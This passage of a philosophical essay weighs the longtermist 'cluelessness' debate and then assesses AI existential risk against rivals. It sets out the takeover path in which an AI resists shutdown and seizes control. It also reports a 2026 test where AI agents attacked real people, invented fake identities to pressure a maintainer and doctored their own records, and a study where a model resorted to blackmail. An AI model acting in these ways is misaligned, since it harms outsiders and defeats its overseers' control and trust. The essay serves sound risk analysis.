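Proponents of long-term work can reply that even a large chance of backfiring need not cancel the expected benefit. Suppose that Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI safety spending had a 0.8 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, as well as its 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing one. The spending would still save 20 billion lives in expectation, on the low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives that Greaves and Tarsney cite. But the whole argument would then depend on a difference of 0.2 in 100,000 between the two probabilities, and Friedman's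 results give no reason to think anyone can judge probabilities that finely.

A more practical reply is that people can change a plan once they know how it might go wrong. Governments can reduce their arsenals and keep enough missiles on submarines to deter an attack. A funder can pay for better detection of new diseases without paying anyone to create them. Friederich would answer that the revised plan may have its own problems. He describes how subsidies limited to popular technologies such as wind and solar power could make it very expensive to eliminate the last emissions. But his example mostly shows that some climate policies are better than others, and the subsidies could still be better than doing nothing.

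Friederich also says that it is surprisingly hard to find a way to reduce existential risk that has no serious chance of backfiring. Searching for dangerous asteroids comes close. Technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could in principle push one towards it, but a catalogue of their orbits is of little use to an attacker without that technology. The projects that longtermists care about most are rarely so safe. An agreement not to build mirror bacteria may be one of the safer ones, because it only requires people to refrain from doing something. The publicity could still tempt someone to build them, but few laboratories would be able to.

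## Considerations nobody has thought of

Shulman thought that a serious search would leave Jane with a short list of considerations. The best answer to him is that this short list may be incomplete. A critic who argues this way doesn't need thousands of extra considerations, because a single missing one can turn a good plan into a harmful one. Anthony DiGiovanni developed this answer in a series of essays in 2025, calling the problem "unawareness".

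Bostrom calls a discovery that reverses the verdict on an action a "crucial consideration". In one of his examples, a person wants to protect humanity from pandemics and nuclear war but has never heard that a very capable AI might pursue goals of its own. That person could sensibly conclude that the world should build superintelligent machines as fast as possible, because they would help with those dangers. Learning about the danger from AI would give them a strong reason to slow down.

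### From past reversals to future ones

People who try to improve the far future have already found several crucial considerations, which could reverse their view of whether an action does good. Preventing extinction might do harm if the survivors spread suffering through space, and so might campaigning for the welfare of conscious computers if public sympathy helped a dangerous AI gain power. DiGiovanni infers that more such considerations probably remain to be found, much as Kyle Stanford inferred from the history of science that today's theories have rivals nobody has conceived of.

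The inference rests on crucial considerations people have already identified, so it doesn't require anyone to name the next one. Shulman could fairly ask a critic to list the thousands of rival dangers that are supposedly easy to think of, but a critic can't list considerations that haven't been thought of yet.

How far past reversals should lower our confidence depends on how common they are. Suppose that n more important discoveries are still to come, and that each independently has a probability r of reversing the verdict. Today's verdict then matches the final one with probability

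½ + ½ × (1 − 2r)<sup>n</sup>.

If r is 30%, today's verdict has a 70% chance of being right with one discovery to come, 58% with two and 53% with three. As long as r is below 50%, the verdict remains slightly better than a coin toss. If acting wrongly would be as bad as wrongly doing nothing, a person who goes by expected value should still follow it. But if r were 70%, three more discoveries would leave today's verdict with a 47% chance of being right. r could be that high if people tend to find the arguments for their own projects first.

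The famous cases may also make r look too high, because a discovery that reverses a popular plan gets a name and a long debate, while one that confirms the plan attracts little notice. To estimate r properly, someone would have to collect all the important considerations found in a given field and count the reversals. DiGiovanni suggests a related study, which would compare how well different forecasting methods held up across fields where crucial considerations turned up at different rates.

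### The unawareness argument premise by premise

DiGiovanni's argument is about impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, however distant they are in space or time. It runs as follows:

1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
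2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no reason to expect this idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that vague.
4. Impartial altruism therefore never justifies preferring one action to another.

He thinks honesty, compassion and love for one's family can still guide us, because they don't depend on the total consequences. He also thinks we can choose a present for an old friend or treat a headache without trouble, since we understand how these things work and have succeeded at them before.

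The first premise rules out the reply that an action simply seems good. The second relies on imprecise credences and a strict rule for using them, under which action A is better than action B only if A has the higher expected value on every probability we consider reasonable. If even one of those probabilities reverses the ranking, DiGiovanni says we can't compare the two.

The third premise is the one that bears on Shulman's short list. DiGiovanni gives two reasons for it. One involves missing considerations. The other is that the possibilities we know about are too broad for us to assign them a value. For example, "a rogue AI takes over" covers an enormous range of futures, some much worse than others.

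His worked example is research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. He divides the future into four outcomes. Rogue AI could settle space, or benevolent humans could, or malevolent humans could, or something else could happen. In one version, the research makes the rogue AI outcome 2 percentage points less likely. It makes the benevolent outcome 1 point more likely, the malevolent outcome 0.1 points and "something else" 0.9 points. The rogue AI future has a value of 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and "something else" zero. If the benevolent future has a value of 2, the research changes expected value by

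0.01 × 2 − 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.001 × 0.2 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future has a value of only 0.2, the result is −0.0122, and the research does harm.

DiGiovanni calls these numbers wild guesses and thinks both results are within reason. Many readers will reject the negative one, since it makes a future under rogue AI more than three times as good as one under benevolent humans. Greaves and MacAskill also think the reasonable range is narrower. In 2021 they denied that any reasonable credence would put the benefit of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives per $100. But this example, like the decision about aerosol research, is hard because of considerations already on the list, and it would be hard even if the list left nothing out.

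### The considerations we find may be a biased sample

DiGiovanni's other reason is that the considerations people find may be quite unlike the ones they miss, because people notice what interests them, read the same books as their friends and follow the early leaders of their movement.

Suppose researchers know of eight considerations in favour of a project and four against it. The table shows how many they have probably missed, depending on how easy each kind is to find.

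| Chance of finding each consideration in favour | Chance of finding each one against | Missing in favour | Missing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12 | 6 |
| 40% | 10% | 12 | 36 |
| 10% | 40% | 72 | 6 |

A project with far more against it than for it could therefore produce the same list of 12 as one with almost everything in its favour. A longer list compiled in the same way wouldn't help. DiGiovanni adds that we can't assume the bias is zero just because we don't know its direction.

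Some bias is plausible, and nobody has to name a missing consideration to show it. Researchers could test for it by paying people who dislike a project to look for reasons against it and people who like it to look for reasons in favour, and comparing how many new ones each group finds. If both groups mostly repeated the existing list, the rows of the table with dozens of missing considerations would become less plausible.

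DiGiovanni's third premise also covers every pair of actions, which makes it very strong. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a hard question isn't necessarily hopeless. Being clueless means that nobody could realistically form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated, and the essay argues that it is far too early to conclude that. This is a good objection to a claim about every pair of actions, but it doesn't show that longtermists have investigated enough to justify a particular plan.

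### The medieval longtermist

Greaves and MacAskill discuss the general problem in the 2025 version of their case for strong longtermism, using the example of longtermists in the Middle Ages. In hindsight, the best thing these people could have done might have been to bring forward the scientific and industrial revolutions, but the benefits of science would not have occurred to them. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. Our situation could be similar.

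This example is awkward for Shulman because a scholar in the year 1200 could have searched diligently and produced a manageable list of considerations about the long-term future, with the salvation of souls near the top. Other scholars might have agreed with the list, but it would still have lacked the most important consideration.

If the scholar had suspected that something was missing, that would not have been a reason to support science in particular, since many other things could just as easily have been missing. At most, it would have been a reason to avoid drastic and irreversible steps, such as converting people by force, and to save some resources for people who might know more.

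Greaves and MacAskill reply that unawareness is like any other lack of information. A doctor may change a treatment after seeing a test result, but the original choice can still have been reasonable. Similarly, the medieval longtermists' failure to think of science doesn't show that they chose irrationally, given what they knew.

DiGiovanni distinguishes the doctor's case from that of the medieval longtermists. The doctor knows the possible results and what each would mean for the patient, so it is clear how to weigh them. The medieval longtermists could not weigh the benefits of science against anything, even roughly. Greaves and MacAskill are right that people can choose reasonably without knowing everything, but the comparison with the doctor doesn't show whether the longtermists knew enough to make one choice more reasonable than another.

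### What is the catch-all worth?

Greaves and MacAskill's other reply is to add a catch-all to the calculation, with its own probability and value. Let k be the average advantage of action A over action B across the possibilities on the list, c the probability of the catch-all, and u the average advantage of A if the catch-all is true. The overall advantage of A is

(1 − c) × k + c × u.

If k is 10 and c is 20%, A is better as long as u is above −40, so we need only some confidence that the unlisted possibilities are not extremely unfavourable. But if c is 90%, A is better only if u is above about −1.1, and a small error in u could change the answer.

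A catch-all is harder to use here than in an estimate of total existential risk. In a risk estimate it needs only a probability, because every unlisted danger is bad by definition. An action's unlisted consequences can be good or bad, so a catch-all for them also needs a value. This is the main objection in a 2025 essay on "determinative unawareness", its term for cases where the unknown consequences decide whether an action is good. According to the essay, Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how to value the catch-all, and neither do most other people who use one.

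The simplest suggestion is to give the unknown consequences a value of zero, because we have no idea whether they are good or bad. That would be right if we had no evidence, as with the old lady crossing the road. But the essay describes evidence on both sides for a donor considering a campaign for stratospheric aerosols. New technologies may have had more unforeseen harms than unforeseen benefits, which suggests a negative value. But people may also be quicker to notice reasons for leaving things alone, so the reasons they miss would tend to favour acting. Nobody knows how to weigh these points, so they need not cancel out.

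To show that we are clueless, a critic therefore needs both good reason to think that considerations are missing and conflicting reasons about which way they point, as in Greaves's complex cluelessness. A critic can have these reasons without naming any of the missing considerations. But the reasons in the essay are claims about technology and psychology, which researchers could test.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed in 2013 that we estimate the catch-all from past surprises. A government considering a new pesticide could check how the unforeseen effects of earlier ones turned out. If those effects had typically cancelled a third of the expected benefit, it could subtract about a third this time, without knowing what the next surprise will be.

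This method makes sense for pesticides, but the 2025 essay argues that longtermists have no suitable past cases. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia that grew for many years, and some climate models from the 1980s predicted later temperatures well. These examples show that people can have a lasting effect or predict one trend, but not that anybody has made the next million years better on the whole.

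The essayist Brian Tomasik suggested looking at what would have worked in the past. An altruist in 1800 could have promoted peace, wise reflection and cooperative institutions, and probably would have done well, so perhaps we should promote them too. The 2025 essay replies that even if this worked for two centuries, the far future may be very different. We know more than the altruist of 1800, but the essay compares this advantage to that of a swimmer who sets off for Greenland from southern Argentina instead of Antarctica.

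That comparison assumes the remaining distance is hopeless, which is the point in dispute. The essay admits it can't prove that no suitable evidence exists, and places the burden of finding some on longtermists. It even describes what such evidence might look like. If harmful civilisations tended to destroy themselves before they developed industry, our survival would suggest that our future is likely to be good.

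Greaves and MacAskill also recommend doing research and saving resources for later generations, who will know more. The essay answers that if we can't tell whether it is good for those generations to exist, we can't tell whether it is good to equip them either. This answer overlooks the case where they are going to exist anyway. Better knowledge could then help them avoid mistakes, though they could also use it to do more harm.

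### Options nobody has considered

People overlook possible actions as well as consequences. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) describes someone chased into a dead end by masked attackers. Running left, running right and fighting all look bad. The best option is to break a weak pipe on the wall and spray the attackers with steam, but the victim doesn't think of it. Many decision theorists would not call the victim irrational, because people can choose only among the options they are aware of.

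Thorstad uses this to argue that strong longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters think. Suppose you have $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be 17 children whose treatment, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the long-term future. But you don't know who they are, so you are choosing among half a dozen charities, and it would be surprising if the long-term effects of any of them outweighed the benefit of saving children's sight.

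A longer list of options is much more likely to include one with such large expected long-term benefits. If one option in a million has them, a list of six will include one about six times in a million, while a list of a million will include at least one about 63% of the time. Thorstad acknowledges that people can divide one option into millions of nearly identical ones, and says that only relevantly different options should count. Lists of risks have the same problem of granularity.

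Much like DiGiovanni's argument, Thorstad's needs only good reason to think that the best options are missing, but it uses their absence differently. We may leave out an option that nobody has thought of when deciding, because it can't help anyone, but a consequence that nobody has thought of will still happen. A short list of known options is therefore a better guide to what we can choose than a short list of known consequences is to what will happen.

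Thorstad also accepts that longtermism can be right when a good option is already known. In the 1990s, for example, the United States Congress could pay astronomers to search for large asteroids. The plan was feasible, the science was well understood, and it didn't matter much whether an even better plan existed.

### The 2026 Cluelessness Critiques Competition

In the summer of 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition, funded by Macroscopic Ventures, for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Entrants could attack a premise, deny that the conclusion followed, or accept the conclusion and say what altruists should do anyway (PhilEvents, *CFP*). The competition drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The top prize for an essay was $2,500, and a decisive critique or original solution could earn up to $50,000 more.

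DiGiovanni was one of the three judges of the essays. Another, Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures, had worked with him on related ideas. The third, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, had written about cluelessness but had no part in DiGiovanni's essays. The judges did not award the $50,000 prize, and Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". That is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because people are often slow to abandon an argument they helped to develop. The judges published detailed comments on the winning essays, which readers can assess for themselves.

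Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that the conclusion doesn't follow even if we accept imprecise credences. Suppose we have no idea how likely some claim is. We can take a certain $40, a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, or a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Neither bet beats the $40 on every probability. But if p is the probability of the claim and we toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, the expected payment is

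½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = $50,

whatever p is. Tossing the coin is therefore better than taking the $40, so at least one preference is justified.

Thornley uses this to rule out any action that isn't the best on some reasonable probability, and recommends choosing one that is. Giving a charity exactly $5 is ruled out, for example, because it is hard to see how further thought could show that it is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. Clifton called the argument "really neat" but doubted that it offers much guidance, which seems right. Staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be best on one reasonable probability and terrible on another. Thornley refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but people who want to know whether to take Jane's job still have very little to go on. The argument doesn't depend on anyone finding the missing considerations, however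 many there are.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, Vinding (2026) argues against DiGiovanni's rule that two actions can't be compared if even one reasonable set of probabilities ranks them differently from the rest. Suppose you could try to save a group of people from a lifetime of torture. On the most optimistic reasonable view, you would prevent all of it, and on the most pessimistic, you would add a billionth of a second to it. The rule implies that you have no impartial reason to try, but that trying would become clearly better if a tiny piece of new evidence ruled out the extra billionth of a second.

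Vinding thinks justification should come in degrees instead. One measure he suggests compares an action with doing nothing. It divides the midpoint of the action's range of expected values by half the width of that range. A range from −1 to 100 gives 49.5 / 50.5, or 0.98, which is strong support. If malaria nets have a certain benefit of 10 and long-term effects anywhere from −100 to 100, they get 0.1. On this measure, uncertainty about the far future weakens the case for nets but doesn't eliminate it.

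The torture example is a strong objection to the rule, but this measure has its own problem because it depends entirely on the two most extreme views. If someone persuades us that a reasonable view could put the value at −200 instead of −1, the score falls from 0.98 to −0.33, even if every other view remains favourable. A critic could therefore lower the score a lot by describing one sufficiently terrible scenario. Vinding offers the measure only as an illustration and says better ones may exist.

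In the comments, DiGiovanni replied that the ends of the range may be so vague that we can't tell which is further from zero. Vinding thinks we sometimes can. He recommends research and building up money and skilled people, because past reversals have mostly affected plans that relied on one scenario for the future. DiGiovanni objected that even these efforts have large side effects we barely understand. They disagree about how strong the evidence is, and neither needs to name a missing consideration.

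The other second-place essay, written under the name Impartial Partially, recommends considering an action's effect on each person, setting aside everyone for whom we can't tell whether it is better or worse, and helping the people who remain. On this view, if a malaria net clearly helps a child today and its effects on every future person are unclear, we should provide the net. DiGiovanni found this partly persuasive but doubted that it would help in practice, since a donation seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. This method too allows for unknown consequences without requiring us to list them.

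Shulman thinks people who use precise numbers make better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because nobody can say which decisions are better without already knowing how to value the consequences. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tried to get around this objection with simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. Simulated agents chose among ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth nothing. An agent with precise credences scored about 661. Another, with imprecise credences, picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out and scored about 670, because it learned from the results. A third also had imprecise credences but always chose the safe option when in doubt, so in 300 runs it never tried a project and learned nothing.

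When the agents got no feedback, however, a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss. This supports DiGiovanni, since nobody gets feedback from the far future. But the essay argues that we can still learn from acting which considerations matter. In its last model, exploring an unfamiliar field a single time reveals whether it is beneficial or harmful. Over 10 periods, exploring is worthwhile only if the chance that the field is beneficial is above 84%, but over 500 periods a 9% chance is enough.

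DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, that we don't know how many periods we have, and that finding some new considerations is different from finding all the decisive ones. The last point is the most important because in the model, one visit reveals everything, whereas a medieval longtermist could have spent a lifetime on missionary work and learned a great deal without thinking of the steam engine.

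Whether people can find the decisive considerations depends partly on why they have missed them. In the shortlisted paper *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) describes learning of an argument about animals that changed the case for an action. West already knew the relevant facts but had never put them together. On this view, people often miss a consideration because they haven't worked out what follows from facts they already have. People in 1200 may have been unable to foresee the benefits of modern science, but if most of the considerations missing today are like West's, the kind of search that Shulman asked for could find them.

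## How to judge a proposed risk, with AI as the test case

Anyone who wants to know how seriously to take a proposed existential risk can compare it with its rivals in five steps:

1. The advocate states, event by event, how the danger would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Until somebody does this, the danger belongs in the catch-all.
2. A critic who says that other dangers have an equally good case describes the best one, or a fair sample of them.
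3. Both sides ask the same five questions about every candidate. Is there a known mechanism? Is there a precedent? Is there evidence that could have gone the other way? Do independent experts support it? Is there something useful to do about it? Whoever answers yes has to show why.
4. Both sides allow for how hard people have searched for evidence about each candidate and how long they have argued over it. Someone who says that a rival looks weak only because nobody has worked on it should do some of the work.
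5. Anyone who estimates the total risk keeps some credence for the catch-all and explains how much.

The burden of proof starts with the advocate, who has to describe a path to extinction before the critic has anything to answer. It then shifts to the critic, who should drop the claim that there are rivals if they can't describe one, but may still find fault with the path itself. Neither side can treat its own view as the default. In a commentary on forecasts of disaster from AI, the philosopher Leonard Dung observes that it is hard to give compelling arguments either for a high probability of catastrophe or for survival.

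The answers to the five questions should not be scored and added up. If any event in the path is impossible, we can rule the danger out however many experts were worried, as with the burning atmosphere. Whether we can do something useful about a danger matters for spending money, but it isn't evidence of how probable the danger is. Humans have never gone extinct, so no danger has an exact precedent, and we have to ask whether parts of the path have happened before.

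Accounting for how much effort has gone into an argument can help either side. People may not have found the best version of a neglected argument, but they also haven't seriously tried to refute it. For example, nobody had seriously tried to refute the fear of particle colliders until physicists checked it.

### Why a critic can bring a sample

A critic can support a claim about thousands of dangers by examining a random sample. Suppose somebody draws 20 plots at random from a collection of 20,000 disaster stories, and a capable team spends a month building the best case for each. If three of the cases are as strong as the case for A, we should expect about 3,000 such cases in the whole collection. The teams would first have to merge stories that have the same cause and call for the same response, because otherwise the 3,000 might all describe the same danger.

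If none of the 20 cases is as strong, that is strong evidence against the claim that someone could make such a case for almost anything. Even if only one plot in ten were good enough, a random sample of 20 would miss them all just 12% of the time. But if one plot in 1,000 were good enough, the sample would miss them all 98% of the time, even though the collection would contain 20 comparable dangers. A critic who believes there are a few dozen such dangers therefore needs a more targeted search than random sampling.

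### From a badly specified goal to extinction

For AI, the advocate's part is largely done. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual path from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, to the end of humanity:

1. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, so they give an AI a goal that differs from what they meant.
2. The AI adopts other goals as means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal.
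3. The AI improves its own abilities, which makes it better at improving them further, until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. People notice that something is wrong and try to change its goals or switch it off, and it resists.
5. It anticipates whatever they do, so they never regain control.

They treat accidents and misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, as a different route to extinction. That seems right, since checking who buys DNA may stop a terrorist but does nothing about an AI that resists being switched off.

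Nobody has shown that any of these events is impossible, but several may not happen. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that an advantage is not always worth the effort of getting it. Controlling the universe would help Grace find a good romance, but taking it over would require so much effort and so many resources that nobody looking for romance should consider it. An AI might need less of both, but the argument works only if takeover is easy enough to be the AI's best plan, and nobody has measured how easy it would be.

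Grace also doubts that self-improvement must be fast, since people already use technology to improve technology without causing runaway progress. Greater intelligence does not always win, either. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. These examples are less reassuring about large numbers of very capable machines. Grace accepts that AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over, so much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and how soon.

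### What AI agents did in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI agents can break into computers. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by itself over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

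In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no sign of real-world harm.

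Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The incident is direct evidence for one part of the path to extinction, because an AI pursuing its assigned goal used harmful means that its operators did not want. The agent's invention of several people to get some code approved is also some evidence against a doubt Grace raised in 2022. Grace suggested that useful AI might work like a long list of reflexes, which could tidy a house but would not find "new and strange routes" to its goal.

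This evidence shows much less about extinction. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task was impossible within its intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. The agents did not try to break out of the isolated system they ran on, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of discovering the problem. A single careful maintainer defeated the worst attempt. The agent was still working on AISI's task, so we can't infer that it had lasting goals of its own.

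AISI could not tell at first whether the agent had treated its targets as part of an exercise, so it replayed the incident and changed the information the agent was given. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

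Anthropic also ran replays. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays all started from one point in the original run, so 83% isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks people in general. But the large difference between models suggests that making AI capable doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour. The behaviour also occurs in another company's models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

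These replays are better evidence than many earlier tests of AI misconduct. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI itself criticized such tests for often relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In a well-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. The researchers kept removing harmless options until the model resorted to blackmail. In July 2026 nobody was trying to produce deception, and the later replays compared several models under similar conditions.

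Tests can also have reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Advocates who cite the July incident as support for their argument should accept that this result counts against it.

Suppose somebody gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction. They think we were 90% likely to have seen an incident like this by now if AI is going to destroy us, and 60% likely if AI is merely unreliable software that people will eventually fix. The incident is then 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so it should raise their estimate to about 4.4%. Somebody who thinks unreliable software would almost certainly do such things should barely change their estimate.

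### What forecasters and AI researchers expect

The best-known forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped specialists on each danger and superforecasters would learn from each other and come to agree. Few forecasters changed their minds, and the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

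There was just as much disagreement within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation rather than special knowledge. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kill everybody. The medians fairly record what thoughtful people believed in 2022, but they don't measure the risk itself.

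Later forecasts asked about slightly different things, so the figures in the table are not strictly comparable.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (the mean was 16.2%) |
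| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
| AI experts, May and June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts, May and June 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes the figure from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores the public's predictions. Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from all causes at 5%, so they attributed most of that risk to AI.

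The newest figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It defines "rapid" progress as AI that can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, and "slow" progress as AI that is still only a capable assistant. It counts a catastrophe if more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by the end. Most disasters of that size would leave billions of survivors, so extinction should be less likely than a catastrophe of this kind. But if an AI took permanent control and killed hardly anybody, that would be an existential catastrophe and would not count.

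The same experts attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. If a thousand other risks were as large as AI, its share would be about 0.1%, so these experts plainly reject the parity argument. The real share may be somewhat lower than they think, because the survey described AI catastrophes separately but left the alternatives under "any cause". In experiments, doctors gave too little weight to diagnoses that nobody had specified for them. But the experts would have to be making an enormous error of this kind to overlook a thousand equally large risks.

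The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over the previous nine months, both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. Forecasts of rapid progress therefore deserve more attention than they did a year ago.

AI researchers' support for the case is broad but shallow. In the 2023 survey, half of those who answered gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of at least 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to take part, arguing that many of the questions took existential risk for granted. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any answers.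 Only 3% named existential risk. The sample covered more than 90 countries, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

Both surveys can be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud or misinformation, which are already happening. The open question shows which risks people think of first, and the numerical one shows what they say about extinction when asked about it. Neither shows how carefully they have thought about extinction. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

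People with a lot of exposure to the subject are often a selected group. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, attendees gave an average estimate of 50.5%, while AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend. The most independent estimates therefore come from superforecasters and from researchers in other parts of AI, and they favour a risk of a few per cent or less.

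### AI compared with aliens and asteroids

We can now ask the same questions about misaligned AI, the alien invasion that critics sometimes compare it to, and a natural danger.

| | Misaligned AI | Alien invasion | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism? | Partly; nobody knows how fast AI would improve or whether it could overpower everyone | Only if hostile aliens exist and can reach us | Yes; dust blocks sunlight and crops fail |
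| Precedent? | Agents have deceived people to finish a task; none has taken lasting control | None | Thousands of small impacts, and a large one that helped to kill the dinosaurs |
| Evidence that could have gone the other way? | Yes, with mixed results | Decades of listening for signals have found nobody | Astronomers have tracked most large asteroids and found none about to hit us |
| Independent expert support? | Broad, but estimates differ more than a hundredfold | Very little | Near-universal, for a small risk |
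| Something useful to do? | Safety research, testing and limits on release, some of which could backfire | Very little | Track asteroids and learn to deflect them |
| Effort so far | Decades of argument by advocates and critics | Many novels, few serious studies | Decades of systematic observation |

The case for an alien invasion is much weaker than the case for AI. AI already exists, and companies are trying to make it more capable, whereas we have no evidence that aliens exist. More work on the alien argument would improve its description of the mechanism but would not provide that evidence, so the difference in effort explains little of the gap between the two cases. The alien case could quickly become stronger if astronomers detected a signal from a nearby star.

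The case that asteroids pose a risk is the strongest of the three by most scientific standards, but the risk is tiny. So two dangers can have equally good evidence and very different probabilities. For AI, the evidence is weaker and the risk estimates are higher, partly because nobody has been able to rule much out. Better evidence could lower those estimates, as it did for asteroids, or raise them.

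This comparison covers only two alternatives, both chosen in advance, and one of them, an alien invasion, is weak, so a critic can fairly ask for a stronger one.

### Do corporations have the same case against them?

Near the end of the 2022 essay, Grace takes the standard argument for AI risk and replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, and those goals differ from humanity's, since a company that cares only about revenue might serve people for a while and then harm them once it is powerful enough. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals. A large corporation can also do things no individual could, which should help it gain still more power. If the argument were sound, we should expect corporations to seize control of the future.

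Grace concludes that the argument for existential risk from AI "proves too much", because it would also show that corporations are an existential risk, which we have good reason to reject. Corporations have caused plenty of harm, but few people think they are about to end humanity. A couple of the premises, including one about machine learning, do not apply to corporations, but Grace does not think they matter much.

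Grace's argument about corporations is the kind of rival that Shulman said nobody produces, or at least close to it. It shares most of its premises with the AI argument, so if the conclusion is wrong for corporations, something is missing from the premises. This one example was more useful for locating the problem than a thousand unrelated dangers would have been.

The obvious reply is that a corporation consists of people. An oil company that decided to kill everyone would need its employees to help, and they and their families would be among the dead. Most would refuse, and some would call the police. A corporation also can't make a thousand copies of its best engineer overnight. Grace expects this reply and answers that advocates should add these differences to the argument. That is fair, and it improves the argument. In the revised version, a system is dangerous if its goals conflict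 with ours, it is far more capable than any human organisation, and it does not depend on human cooperation.

Corporations no longer fit that description, so they are not a counterexample. But the case is harder to prove, because advocates have to show that future systems won't need a person's approval or will be able to get it. In July 2026, the Mythos 5 agent still needed one person's approval for its code and didn't get it.

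In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that earlier work has answered each of Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the AI argument avoids it. They also think current methods for aligning AI are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. If a small revision does avoid Grace's comparison with corporations, she has refuted only one common way of stating the case for AI risk.

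Some people might instead accept the comparison and start worrying about corporations. One reader of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that those most afraid of AI might say large corporations scare them almost as much. Governments would be a better example, since the largest are more powerful than any company and some have enough nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe. If powerful organisations really are an existential danger, they would be another candidate for the list and wouldn't show that the argument gives false alarms.

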